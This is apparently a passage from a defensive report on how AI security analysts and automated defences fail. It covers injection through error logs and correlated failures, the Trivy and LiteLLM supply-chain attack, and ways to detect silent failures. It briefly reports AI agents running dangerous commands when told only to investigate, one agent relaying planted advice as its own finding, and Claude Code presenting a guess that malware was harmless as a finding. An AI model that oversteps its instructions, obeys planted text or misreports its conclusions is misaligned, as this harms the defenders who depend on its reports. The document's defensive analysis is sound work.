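Telling the models to investigate without carrying out any fixes cut the rate to below 2% for seven of them, but Llama's rate was still 30%. Shah's agents had unusually broad powers, and commands counted as dangerous only if they matched a fixed list of patterns, so the rates are a poor guide to any particular SOC product. An agent without permission to run such commands could not do this kind of damage. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that in August 2026 researchers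 from the security company Tenet demonstrated such attacks on agents connected to three commercial monitoring services. In one attack, an agent passed planted advice to another agent as its own finding.

### When automatic responses act on false alerts

OWASP's scenario of agents that shut down healthy services because of a false alert is hypothetical, but ordinary faults have caused similar outages.

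In April 2025, administrators at many organisations found that Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, had locked their users out. Cybersecurity News reports that Microsoft had accidentally logged some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in, and cancelled them as a precaution. The cancellation set off false alerts that the users' credentials might have been stolen. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* instead attributes the lockouts to a new feature that looks for leaked passwords, though it also reports Microsoft's explanation about the tokens.

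Both explanations may be partly right. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that Microsoft gave different users different reasons. Neither explanation involves an error by a machine-learning model, so the case is evidence about automatic lockouts, not AI.

A much larger outage on 18 November 2025 also involved a machine-learning defence (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and one of its models scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. A database change added duplicate entries to one of the model's configuration files. Cloudflare's systems automatically sent the file to every machine on its network, where it exceeded a fixed size limit.

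On machines with newer software, the traffic system crashed and visitors saw error pages. On older machines it kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots would have blocked large numbers of real people. They would also have had trouble changing their rules, because most users couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel during the outage. The panel's login page used another Cloudflare security tool, which had failed too.

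The fault that caused false alarms in one defence also weakened Cloudflare's email security. The email service temporarily lost a source of information about the reputation of network addresses, and its spam detection became less accurate.

Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, though there was none, because the network kept recovering and failing again as good and bad files alternated. The company's status page, which runs outside its own network, also went down by coincidence. Restoring most traffic took about three hours. An intruder who deliberately caused such an outage might keep defenders investigating the wrong cause for a similar time.

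Cloudflare has since set its systems to keep using the last working configuration if possible. Otherwise, they let traffic through or block it, depending on what Cloudflare has decided for each product. Either choice can spread the failure, since letting all traffic through may admit attacks and blocking it all cuts off real users.

### When several defences share a weakness

Suppose a company has three layers of defence that each miss 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, one attack in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three.

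Now suppose half of each layer's misses come from one weakness that all three share, such as a language model that believes the same planted text. Out of 1,000 attacks, 50 exploit that weakness and get past every layer. Each layer also misses 50 of the other 950, but those misses are independent, so the chance that all three layers miss the same attack is tiny:

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)³ ≈ 5.01%

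About 50 attacks in a thousand now succeed instead of one, even though each layer is as accurate as before. Adding more layers with the same weakness barely helps.

| Number of layers | Attacks missed if the layers are independent | Attacks missed if half of each layer's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

The 5% also assumes that attackers stumble on the weakness by chance. An attacker who knows about it would get through every time.

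Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a general formula for this effect. It describes a flaw that one AI system introduces and another fails to catch, but the same algebra works for two detectors with miss rates m₁ and m₂:

share of attacks that both miss = (average m₁ × average m₂) + covariance of m₁ and m₂

The covariance is positive when the attacks that tend to fool one detector also tend to fool the other. In the two-layer example, the first term is 1% and the covariance adds about 4.3 percentage points. Ghanem suggests dividing the observed rate of joint failures by the rate that independence would predict. A ratio of 1 means the safeguards fail independently. In the three-layer example, the ratio is about 50.

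Even safeguards built separately rarely fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than chance would predict. Some inputs are hard for everyone, and programmers with similar training make similar mistakes.

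In the alert study by Tsegai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 investigated alerts using five different methods. If the methods had failed independently, all five would have missed about nine of the 225 attack alerts, based on their individual miss rates. All five missed 26, nearly three times as many. The shared model may explain part of this, but some alerts were hard to identify as attacks. Two of the 26 matched harmless log entries in everything but the time and a process number.

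The five methods still differed enough to be useful together. At least one escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, or 88%, compared with 60% for the best single method. But a SOC that escalated every alert flagged by any method would also have escalated 143 harmless ones.

Copies of one model add less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model. The number of independent forecasters that n such agents are worth is:

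n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For ten agents this gives about 1.4. Their combined forecasts were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone, which was right 70.2% of the time. A SOC that asks the same model ten times whether the clerk was travelling would probably learn little more than from asking once.

Buying AI defences from different vendors protects against shared failures less than it might seem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. Ghanem cites evidence that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points to overlapping training data, similar designs and similar training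 methods as reasons for shared errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, but these figures probably overstate how much the models' flaws overlap. An error here is the difference between the probability a model gave and what happened. If three good forecasters each give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, all three have the same error, even though none has a flaw.

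Evidence from programming is more relevant, since a program either works or fails. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Ghanem cites both it and the 2026 study of coding agents as evidence of substantial joint failure. No comparable measurement exists for a SOC's combination of detector, AI analyst and response software, so the 50% in the worked example is an assumption.

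A SOC can check what its defensive layers have in common. Two products from different vendors may run on the same licensed model, use the same threat feed or take data from the same SIEM. Planted text can't manipulate a fixed rule that counts failed logins, so such a rule complements a language model well. But if a laptop has stopped sending logs, both will miss whatever happens on it.

Giving agents separate roles doesn't solve that problem either. In a second scenario that Tsegai and colleagues tested, the first agent searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found nothing except the original alert. The judge and the agent assigned to challenge the first agent's decision saw the same incomplete evidence, and all three agreed to dismiss a real attack.

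A human reviewer can also share the AI's errors. Ghanem points out that if reviewers read the AI's verdict before forming their own view, as some analysts in Microsoft's trial did, their judgement is no longer independent of the AI's.

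## Has this happened?

Experiments have reproduced most of the chain's five links one at a time, and all five have occurred in real incidents. But a compromised AI defence did not cause the whole sequence in any of the four cases below. The closest case began in 2026, when attackers used Trivy, an ordinary security scanner, to steal passwords and access keys from the companies that ran it.

### How attackers turned Trivy against its users

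Trivy is a free program, maintained by the company Aqua Security, that checks software for known flaws. It mainly compares a program's components with lists of published vulnerabilities, and it is not an AI detector. Many companies run it in their build pipelines, the automated steps that test and package software before release. Those pipelines hold the passwords and access tokens needed to publish the finished software.

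The attack began in late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and took a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (Sharma, 2026) dates the break-in to 28 February and attributes it to an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw. Aqua disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, and the attackers kept their access for another 18 days.

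On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, the attackers altered Trivy's releases. Many companies run Trivy through an add-on for GitHub and choose a version by its tag, a label that points to a copy of the code. Anyone with the right permission can move a tag to a different copy. The attackers moved 76 of the add-on's 77 tags, and all seven tags of a related installer, to copies containing malware. They also used Trivy's own release system to publish a malicious version of the scanner, numbered 0.69.4. Companies that had changed nothing ran the attackers' code the next time their pipelines started.

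The altered add-on first collected any passwords, tokens and keys it could find and sent them, encrypted, to a web address that misspelled Aqua Security's name. Then it ran the real scan. Microsoft (2026), which observed the attack on affected machines, also found that the scans finished with the expected output, so a pipeline operator would have seen a normal, successful security check.

Someone who looked up the altered versions on GitHub might have been reassured too. The attackers had copied the author names, dates and descriptions of the originals, and GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside each altered version. The forgery had flaws, though few users would have had any reason to look for them. Some copies were dated 2021 or 2022 but were built on code from March 2026, and they lacked the digital signatures of the originals.

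### The warning that attackers buried

Aqua Security reports that the Trivy team identified and contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, roughly three hours after it began. But it also tells users that the malicious scanner was available until 21:42, and the altered add-on until 05:40 the next morning, almost 12 hours after the attack began.

A monitoring tool from StepSecurity, the company that published Sharma's account, detected the theft in several open-source projects. The tool keeps a list of the addresses that each pipeline normally contacts, and the misspelled address wasn't on it. This check worked because it didn't depend on the scanner's reports. In one of those projects, an automatic updating program had proposed switching to the malicious copy of the add-on, and the pipeline ran that copy while testing the proposal.

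Meanwhile, somebody deleted the page where Aqua had disclosed the February break-in and where users had been discussing the new attack. One user suspected the attackers had deleted it to slow the response, which is plausible but unconfirmed. At 22:13 UTC, another user opened a new discussion to ask where the page had gone. At 23:56, a participant there confirmed that version 0.69.4 was malicious and listed signs of infection saved from the deleted page.

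Five minutes later, two accounts posted taunts in the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group. At 00:08, at least 17 accounts posted generic praise within one second, including "this solved my issue" and "worked perfectly for me". As in alert flooding, the attackers left the warning in place but made it harder to find. Their target was the wider public, who had to scroll past the spam to learn that their scanner was stealing from them.

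### How Aqua responded

Aqua deleted the malicious releases, restored or removed the altered tags, and published safe versions and guidance on 20 March. It told users to assume that attackers had stolen every secret an affected pipeline could reach, and to replace those secrets.

But the attackers still had a way in. On 22 March they published two more malicious versions, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, on Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software. Later that day they made some of Aqua's internal code public. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned anyone who had downloaded the affected packages between the evening of 19 March and the early hours of 23 March.

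Aqua noticed this second wave while it was bringing in the incident-response company Sygnia. Aqua also revoked credentials across its systems and began moving away from long-lived access tokens. By 1 April it had nearly finished its investigation. It found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems. Those products take in code from the free version only after a delay and a security review.

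### From Trivy to LiteLLM

One of the pipelines that ran the altered add-on belonged to LiteLLM, an AI gateway through which companies send requests to different providers' language models. The gateway also manages access keys and tracks costs. *When the Security Scanner Became the Weapon* (Hartman and Johnson, 2026) explains that the add-on took the token LiteLLM used to publish new versions on PyPI, the main public store of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the company believes the compromise originated from Trivy.

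On 24 March, five days after the attack on Trivy, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the first at 10:39 UTC. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times before PyPI blocked them 2 hours and 32 minutes later. LiteLLM gives the exposure as about 40 minutes, but PyPI runs the store and has the records.

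There were certainly fewer victims than downloads, since one pipeline may download the same package many times a day. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were set to fetch the newest version automatically. Customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged gateway were unaffected, because it specifies exact versions of its components.

The malware in LiteLLM stole credentials, as the malware in Trivy had. It wasn't designed to change a model's answers. But a SOC's AI analyst may well reach its model through a gateway like LiteLLM, and an attacker who controlled the gateway could in principle change the alerts the model reads or the verdicts it returns. Hartman and Johnson cite the security company Wiz, which found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it monitors.

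The attackers also compromised software other than LiteLLM. On 20 March, a self-spreading program used stolen tokens to infect at least 66 packages in npm, a public store of JavaScript software. On 23 March, the attackers altered add-ons from Checkmarx, another maker of security scanners. *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026), a 27 March advisory from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, also lists a compromised package from the communications company Telnyx. Microsoft reports that by late April the campaign had reached a tool from the password manager Bitwarden. Hartman and Johnson point out that the most diligent organisations, which scanned every build, were the most exposed.

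In late March, the security company Mandiant estimated that the campaign had affected more than 1,000 business software environments and expected the number to reach 5,000 to 10,000. In August, *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) put the total at more than 1,000 organisations. The security company Cantina reports that one credential exposed through Trivy gave access to a European Commission cloud account.

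Martin (2026) reports in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* that Australian police charged two men from the Perth area on 26 August and allege that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP. The two men face a total of 14 charges.

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March, but attackers got through again. According to LiteLLM (2026), its own pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version on 21 October. A customer who checked the signature would therefore have found it valid. LiteLLM's summaries of the October attack don't mention Trivy.

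### The AI assistant that cleared the malware

An engineer at FutureSearch, an AI research company, found the malicious LiteLLM version because the malware had a bug. The engineer's code editor had installed LiteLLM automatically as part of a plug-in, six minutes after the second malicious version appeared. The bug made the malware keep starting new copies of itself until about 11,000 processes froze the engineer's laptop. The engineer forced the laptop to shut down at 11:09 UTC.

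FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the exchange in which the engineer then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to work out what had gone wrong. Claude Code examined the laptop's records and concluded that the strange commands were "not malware" but a normal way for programming tools to pass code around. It reported no signs of malicious activity and suggested that one of its own sessions had got stuck in a loop.

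The engineer then supplied the start of the suspicious code, copied from a photograph of the screen. The assistant took it as further support for its theory. Later it blamed an update to the code editor. It did not identify the attack until 11:40, when a search of the installed software turned up the malicious file. By then the engineer had told it several times to keep looking.

The assistant was doing the same kind of work as a SOC's AI analyst, though it wasn't one, and nobody had compromised it. Runaway programs are far more common than undiscovered malware, so the harmless explanation was a sensible first guess. The assistant made the ordinary mistake of presenting that guess as a finding, with a tidy explanation and a list of recommendations. An engineer who accepted the finding would have gone back to work with stolen passwords still in use.

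In the invented case, the analyst accepted the AI's explanation. This engineer had just watched a laptop freeze, so they had a strong reason to doubt that all was well, which an analyst reading a closed case the next morning usually doesn't have.

The assistant also made the response much faster once it had found the file. It explained what the malware did, confirmed that PyPI was still distributing it, and worked out who to contact. The engineer emailed PyPI at 11:58 and published a warning at 12:02, less than an hour after the forced shutdown.

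Attackers tried to hide this warning too. At 13:03, FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reported that the project owner's account had closed the public discussion as "not planned" and that hundreds of bots were filling it with junk. FutureSearch inferred from this that the attackers controlled the owner's account.

### 3CX: correct alerts dismissed as false

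In March 2023, customers of the business telephone company 3CX began to receive alerts about its desktop app from SentinelOne, whose security software uses machine learning to recognise suspicious behaviour. The alerts were correct, because attackers had broken into 3CX and inserted malware into the app, which 3CX then distributed as a normal update with its own valid digital signature.

On 22 March, customers asked on 3CX's support forum whether SentinelOne's alerts were false. Some assumed they were, and 3CX's support staff advised customers to contact SentinelOne. The security company CrowdStrike publicly identified an attack on 29 March, and 3CX confirmed it the next day. For about a week, customers had correct alerts from a working AI defence, but many didn't know whether to believe them.

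Their doubt was understandable. Security products often flag harmless business software, and this program had a valid signature and came from a known supplier. The base rate made a false alarm the more likely explanation. Vuksan (2026) uses the breach in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts. An AI analyst that gave the same weight to the supplier's reputation could have closed these alerts in seconds.

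The 3CX attack spread from one supplier to another, as the attack on Trivy did. Mandiant traced it to a 3CX employee who had installed a trading program on a personal computer. Attackers had already tampered with that program at its maker, Trading Technologies.

### The 2003 blackout: an alarm system that went quiet

On 14 August 2003, a power failure cut off about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The official investigation, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, found several causes, including overgrown trees under power lines. Another was that operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, didn't know their alarm software had stopped working. The case involved neither AI nor an attack.

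The task force's final report (2004) puts the failure shortly after 14:14 local time. The control room's screens stayed on but showed no new alarms, and the operators took this to mean that nothing was wrong. At 14:32, a neighbouring company called about a line that had briefly failed, and FirstEnergy's operators found no alarm for it.

The computer that ran the alarm software failed at 14:41, and a backup took over automatically. But the backup received the alarm software in the same frozen state and also failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main computer by 15:08. They checked and found all the expected programs running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. Alarms still weren't reaching the operators, but the technicians didn't ask them whether any were arriving.

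Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major power lines failed after touching trees. Each failure shifted more electricity onto the remaining lines. The operators recognised the alarm problem at about 15:42, almost an hour and a half after it began. Just after 16:05, another major line failed, and the blackout spread across the region within minutes. The task force concluded that cutting power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron before that line failed could have prevented the wider blackout.

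A SOC could make the technicians' mistake with an AI defence by assuming that alerts are reaching someone because the program is running and restarted successfully.

### CrowdStrike: one faulty update, millions of crashes

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon security software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update contained rules for recognising suspicious behaviour. Falcon also uses machine learning, but neither a machine-learning error nor an attack caused the crashes.

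According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, the update used 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it looked in the wrong part of the computer's memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's program for checking updates before release also contained an error and approved the file. Earlier updates of the same type had worked, so CrowdStrike relied on the approval and sent the file to customers everywhere at once.

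CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the affected computers crashed each time they started. Staff had to repair large numbers of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Criminals exploited the confusion by offering fake repair tools that contained malware.

The crashes were a common-cause failure, since they all came from the same file, but the cancelled flights were part of a cascade. Cloudflare's outage 16 months later began in a similar way.

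### The cases compared

The table sets the cases against the links in the invented case.

| | Trivy and LiteLLM, 2026 | 3CX, 2023 | Blackout, 2003 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI defence? | No | Yes, and its alerts were correct | No | Yes, but no model made a mistake |
| Entry | Stolen access token | Tampered program on an employee's computer | No attacker | No attacker |
| Wrong verdict | Scans looked normal during the theft | None from the detector | Alarms stopped | A checking program approved a faulty file |
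| Human acceptance | Users had no reason to doubt the scans | People took correct alerts for false ones | Operators took silence for safety | Staff relied on the approval |
| Spread | Stolen credentials opened other projects | Malware passed from one supplier to another, then to customers | Line failures overloaded other lines | Crashes disrupted airlines and other services |
| Late discovery | Hours for the altered releases, weeks for the leftover access | About a week after the first alerts | Almost an hour and a half | No, the crashes were obvious |

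The Trivy attack has an entry in every row, but its "wrong verdict" differs from the one in the clerk's case. The scanner may have reported correctly on the software it examined. The scan was falsely reassuring because it looked normal while it was also stealing secrets.

### Why a full case could stay hidden

A complete chain inside an AI defence would probably leave much less public evidence than the attack on Trivy. Trivy is an open project, so Sharma could reconstruct much of the attack to the minute from GitHub's public records. When an AI analyst closes an alert, the evidence stays with the company and perhaps its supplier. Outsiders can't examine it, and the company has little reason to while the case is marked harmless.

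Discovery may depend on luck. People noticed the LiteLLM malware because a programming mistake in it froze a laptop. In the invented case, the SOC learned of the intrusion only because a supplier complained about an unpaid invoice. An intruder who copied documents and left might never give anyone a reason to reopen the alert.

Even a SOC that finds the intrusion may not learn why its AI analyst missed it. To show that planted text caused the wrong verdict, investigators would need the exact log entries and instructions the model was given, the model's version and its original answer. By the nineteenth day, some of these may be gone. If investigators run the model again, it may give a different verdict, and they would not know whether the first error was caused by an attack or by chance. They might report only that the SOC had misclassified an alert.

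Companies also have reasons to keep such a finding private. Naming the product and explaining how an attacker fooled it could invite others to try the same thing and embarrass both the customer and the vendor. Disclosure rules don't necessarily require companies to reveal these details. Rules the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 require listed companies to describe the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of a serious cyberattack, but allow them to leave out technical details of their security systems if publishing those details would hinder their response.

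Complete cases may also be rare, because most organisations still have people review at least some of their AI's verdicts, and attackers often have easier methods. TeamPCP, for example, used a stolen token to publish malware under a trusted name, so it didn't need to fool a model.

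## How can a team tell that its AI defence has failed?

In the invented case, the SOC learned of the intrusion nineteen days late, when a supplier phoned. Until then, its queue had looked the same as in any quiet month. *AI-led security centres warned over missed threats* (Lagonsin, 2026) quotes Yasir Zahid of the security company Secure.com, who calls a missed attack "a silent one".

A month without alerts is slight evidence that a defence has failed. Suppose a company suffers an intrusion in one month out of ten, and a working defence catches 90% of intrusions. A working defence will then raise no alert in 91% of months, made up of the 90% without an intrusion and the 1% in which it misses one. A defence that has failed completely will never raise an alert. A team that was 95% sure its defence worked should therefore be about 94.5% sure after a month without alerts.

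To learn more, the team has to create something the defence ought to notice, or examine the same activity without the defence's help.

### Watching for missing telemetry

A detection rule can only react to records it receives. If an intruder switches off a log source, or a format change stops the SIEM from reading its records, no rule fires and the dashboards may look fine, as the security podcast Blueprint points out. The team needs a separate monitor to check that every expected source is reporting and sending roughly its usual volume.

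The total volume of logs can look normal even when one source has stopped reporting. In a company with 2,000 laptops, if one laptop stops sending logs, the volume of laptop logs falls by about 0.05%. The documentation for deadair, an open-source monitoring tool listed on pkg.go.dev, describes a similar problem in which two firewalls write to the same table and one stops, but the table still looks active because the other keeps reporting. The tool finds the gap by checking smaller slices of the table.

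Such a monitor can be slow. Palo Alto Networks' *Logs were not collected from a data source for an abnormally long time* (2026) describes a low-severity alert with a 30-day training period and a one-day test period. Those settings are reasonable for a laptop whose owner may be on holiday, but sources such as the sign-in service and the payments system should have a shorter limit and a higher severity rating. An intruder can steal a payment in less than a day, and a low-severity alert could wait at the bottom of an overloaded queue.

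The AI analyst also needs the monitor's list of sources that are sending no logs. In the alert study by Tsegai and colleagues, four of the five investigation methods dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches returned no records. An empty result may only mean that logs are missing, so a SOC could stop its agent from closing any alert that depends on a source on that list.

Missing logs are common even without an attacker. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) describes 338 million simulated attacks that the security company Picus ran in its customers' systems in the first half of 2026. Problems with log collection caused 41% of the failures in detection rules, down from 50% a year earlier. The customers' defences blocked only 1% of simulated attempts to interfere with the record of typed commands.

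A telemetry monitor can't verify that the records it receives are complete or true. An intruder who leaves logging on and removes a few lines barely changes the log volume. The clerk's intruder didn't interfere with the logs at all, so this check would not have detected the intrusion.

### Running seeded tests

A seeded test is a harmless imitation attack that the team inserts to check that the defence reports it. For example, the team could sign in to a test account from a country where the company has no staff. Ordinary alerts reveal little about missed attacks because almost all of them are harmless, but the team knows the defence should report every seeded test.

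Suppose the defence normally catches 90% of these tests and the team runs 30 a week. It should expect about three misses. If m is the chance of missing each test, the chance of at least eight misses is:

sum, for k from 8 to 30, of C(30, k) × m^k × (1 − m)^(30 − k)

C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 30 tests the defence misses. The table shows the chance that an alarm would go off in a given week if the team set it at eight or six misses.

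| True catch rate | Alarm at 8 or more misses | Alarm at 6 or more misses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (normal) | 0.8% | 7% |
| 80% | 24% | 57% |
| 70% | 72% | 92% |
| 60% | 96% | 99% |

If the alarm is set at eight misses, the team would get a false alarm about once in two and a half years and would notice a fall to 60% almost at once. A fall to 80% would usually take longer to notice, with about a two-thirds chance of an alarm within four weeks. If the alarm is set at six misses, the team would notice smaller declines sooner but get about four false alarms a year.

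These figures hold only if the tests are independent. Thirty copies of the same test provide little more evidence than one, because a defence that misses the first will probably miss the rest.

The team also needs tests that its defence normally catches, and these may be hard to find. In the Picus simulations, customers' systems logged 58% of the attacks but raised alerts for only 14%. Picus sells such simulations, and some attacks that the tools blocked may not have needed an alert. A defence that normally catches 14% of tests would miss all 30 about 1% of the time. To keep false alarms that rare, the team could raise an alarm only when the defence missed every test, but a defence whose catch rate had halved would miss every test only 11% of the time.

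The choice of tests matters just as much. Picus found that customers blocked about 90% of attempts to spread between machines by one common method, but only about 10% of attempts to look around and collect data. A team that tested only the first kind would get a misleadingly good result.

### Testing the people as well

In 2003, FirstEnergy's technicians confirmed that their alarm software was running but did not confirm that alarms were reaching the operators. A team can avoid this mistake in a seeded test by counting the test as passed only if the right person receives the case and responds within a set time. The test can also reveal alert flooding, because the defence fails if the AI analyst correctly escalates the case but it then waits two days behind 3,000 false alerts.

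A red-team exercise, in which friendly attackers attempt a realistic break-in, tests the whole SOC this way. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* (Starks, 2026) covers two such exercises, in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used much the same methods against a water operator and a government body.

The water operator's SOC isolated the infected machines within 2 to 20 minutes. Breached.Company (2026) reports that CISA had to give its red team access to a machine so the exercise could continue. The team eventually took over the operator's whole Windows network, but the SOC detected parts of that attack too.

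The government body's SOC never responded. Thousands of false alerts had buried the real ones, and Cyber Security News reports that analysts dismissed at least one genuine alert because they couldn't identify the server's owner. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), the red team read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed. A real intruder could do the same, so the schedule of seeded tests shouldn't be in a mailbox on the network under test.

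These exercises tested ordinary security tools and the people who use them, and two organisations are too few to show how common either result is. Still, the exercises show why a test shouldn't end when an alert appears. The government body's tools had raised real alerts, so it could have passed a test that only counted alerts.

Tests can also fail silently. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an AI personal assistant with thousands of automated tests and checks. For months, 67 of the checks had been running on empty text, so they could not have detected any faults. Wu's remedy is to break the system deliberately and confirm that each check detects the fault. A SOC could briefly disconnect a test laptop's log feed and see whether the telemetry monitor reports it.

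### Reviewing closed alerts at random

Seeded tests measure how a defence handles imitation attacks. To learn how it handles real ones, a team can pick closed alerts at random and have a person reinvestigate each from the raw records. The reviewer shouldn't see the AI's verdict first, because analysts in Microsoft's trial missed far more attacks when they had seen it.

Suppose the reviewers examine 300 closed alerts and find no missed attacks. If a share p of all closed alerts are missed attacks, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is 4.9% at p = 1%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but it can't rule out a rate just below that. In 100,000 closed alerts, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 missed attacks. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews with no missed attacks.

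Random review works even less well when the missed attacks are few. Suppose five intrusions lie hidden among the 100,000 closed alerts, with one alert each, and the team reviews 1,000 at random. Each hidden alert has a 1% chance of selection, so the chance of selecting at least one is:

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

At five minutes each, those reviews would take 83 hours. The team would need to review about 13,000 alerts for an even chance of selecting at least one of the five, and about 45,000 for a 95% chance. The 4.9% figure also assumes that the reviewer always recognises an attack. At the rates from Microsoft's trial, it would fall to about 4.1% for reviewers who don't see the AI's verdict and 2.7% for those who do.

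A rate of five in 100,000 may not be far from reality. The Hacker News (2026) describes an analysis of 25 million alerts by Intezer, a company that sells an AI analyst. The analysis estimates that an average organisation has 450,000 alerts a year, and that about 54 of those labelled low-severity or informational are real threats. That is 12 for every 100,000 alerts. The estimate is rough, and the article wrongly presents 54 as 1% of 450,000. The 1% is probably a share of confirmed incidents.

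Tevet (2025) reports in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* that Intezer's analysts check the company's own product by reviewing a random 5% of alerts, and that they measure quality with a margin of error below 2%. That is precise enough to detect a drop in overall accuracy from 98% to 90%. But five hidden alerts in 100,000 are only 0.005% of the total, which is 400 times smaller than a margin of 2 percentage points. A 5% sample would include at least one of the five only 23% of the time.

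### Choosing which alerts to review

A team can improve its chances of finding a hidden intrusion by reviewing more of the alerts where a miss would do the most harm. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 closed alerts concern payments accounts, and all five hidden intrusions are among them. If the team spends half of its 1,000 reviews on those 2,000 alerts, it has about a 76% chance of selecting at least one of the five. The other 500 reviews should still sample the remaining alerts, because an intruder may not be after payments. The findings of Tsegai and colleagues also suggest reviewing more of the cases that an AI analyst closed after an empty search.

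InfoGuard, a Swiss security provider, uses this kind of weighted sample. Each week, software randomly selects cases, with a higher quota for critical ones, and reviewers check them against a mandatory checklist (Bortoluzzi, 2026, *AI Analyses in the SOC*). A single overlooked serious incident puts a case in the worst error class, however good the rest of the paperwork is. Bortoluzzi doesn't report how many errors the reviews have found.

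The method adapts ISO 2859-1, a standard for factory inspection. Inspectors take larger samples when quality drops and smaller ones when it stays high. This is efficient for factory parts, which don't change in response to inspection, but an attacker can wait for a run of good results, when the SOC reviews the fewest cases. A SOC that uses this method needs a minimum sample size that applies however good recent results are.

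The sample should include uninvestigated alerts as well as closed ones. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts, And Many Later Become Incidents* (2026) reports that teams in Prophet Security's survey left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated. Sixty percent of respondents said that at least one such alert later turned out to be a serious incident.

One US federal agency could have found an intrusion by reading such an alert. According to CISA's account, quoted by Anvilogic, intruders entered on 11 July 2024 and the agency missed an alert four days later. The intrusion went undetected for three weeks. CISA lists the agency's failure to review alerts continuously as one of three lessons from the incident.

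### Comparing the defence with a second sensor

A team can check its AI defence against an independent sensor that observes the same activity in a different way. For example, a network monitor can record a laptop's connections even if an intruder has disabled the laptop's security software. The team looks for intrusions that one system reported and the other didn't.

The overlap between the two systems also gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose the AI defence finds 40 real intrusions in a year, the second sensor finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The AI defence caught 24 of the sensor's 30, or 80%. If it catches 80% of all intrusions, there were 50 in total:

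(40 × 30) / 24 = 50

Together the two systems found 46 different intrusions, so about four escaped both. This estimate works only if the systems fail independently. If they share a weakness, the estimate will be too low.

A second check can reveal infections that security software has wrongly marked as resolved. The Hacker News reports that Intezer followed up 82,000 alerts by scanning the memory of the machines involved, and found active infections in 2,600 cases. In 51% of those cases, the original security software had already marked the threat as "mitigated". This suggests that a team shouldn't rely on a tool's own report that it has removed a threat. However, the figure doesn't mean that 51% of all "mitigated" threats are still active, and Intezer has a commercial interest in the result.

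Many organisations lack a useful second sensor. Drawing on incident-response work, Perez (2026) describes in *Building a Detection Foundation* how organisations repeatedly rely on a single source of telemetry, usually the security software on laptops and servers. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a report on an earlier red-team exercise, describes the same weakness in a critical-infrastructure organisation. The federal agency that missed the July alert had a public web server without such software, so comparing two tools that both ran on protected machines would not have covered that server.

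### Setting out decoys

A decoy is a fake account, password or file that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it is suspicious. Decoys avoid much of the base-rate problem because harmless activity rarely involves them. The clerk's employer could leave a decoy password for an old payments system in the clerk's mailbox and set up an alert to the SOC for any attempt to use it.

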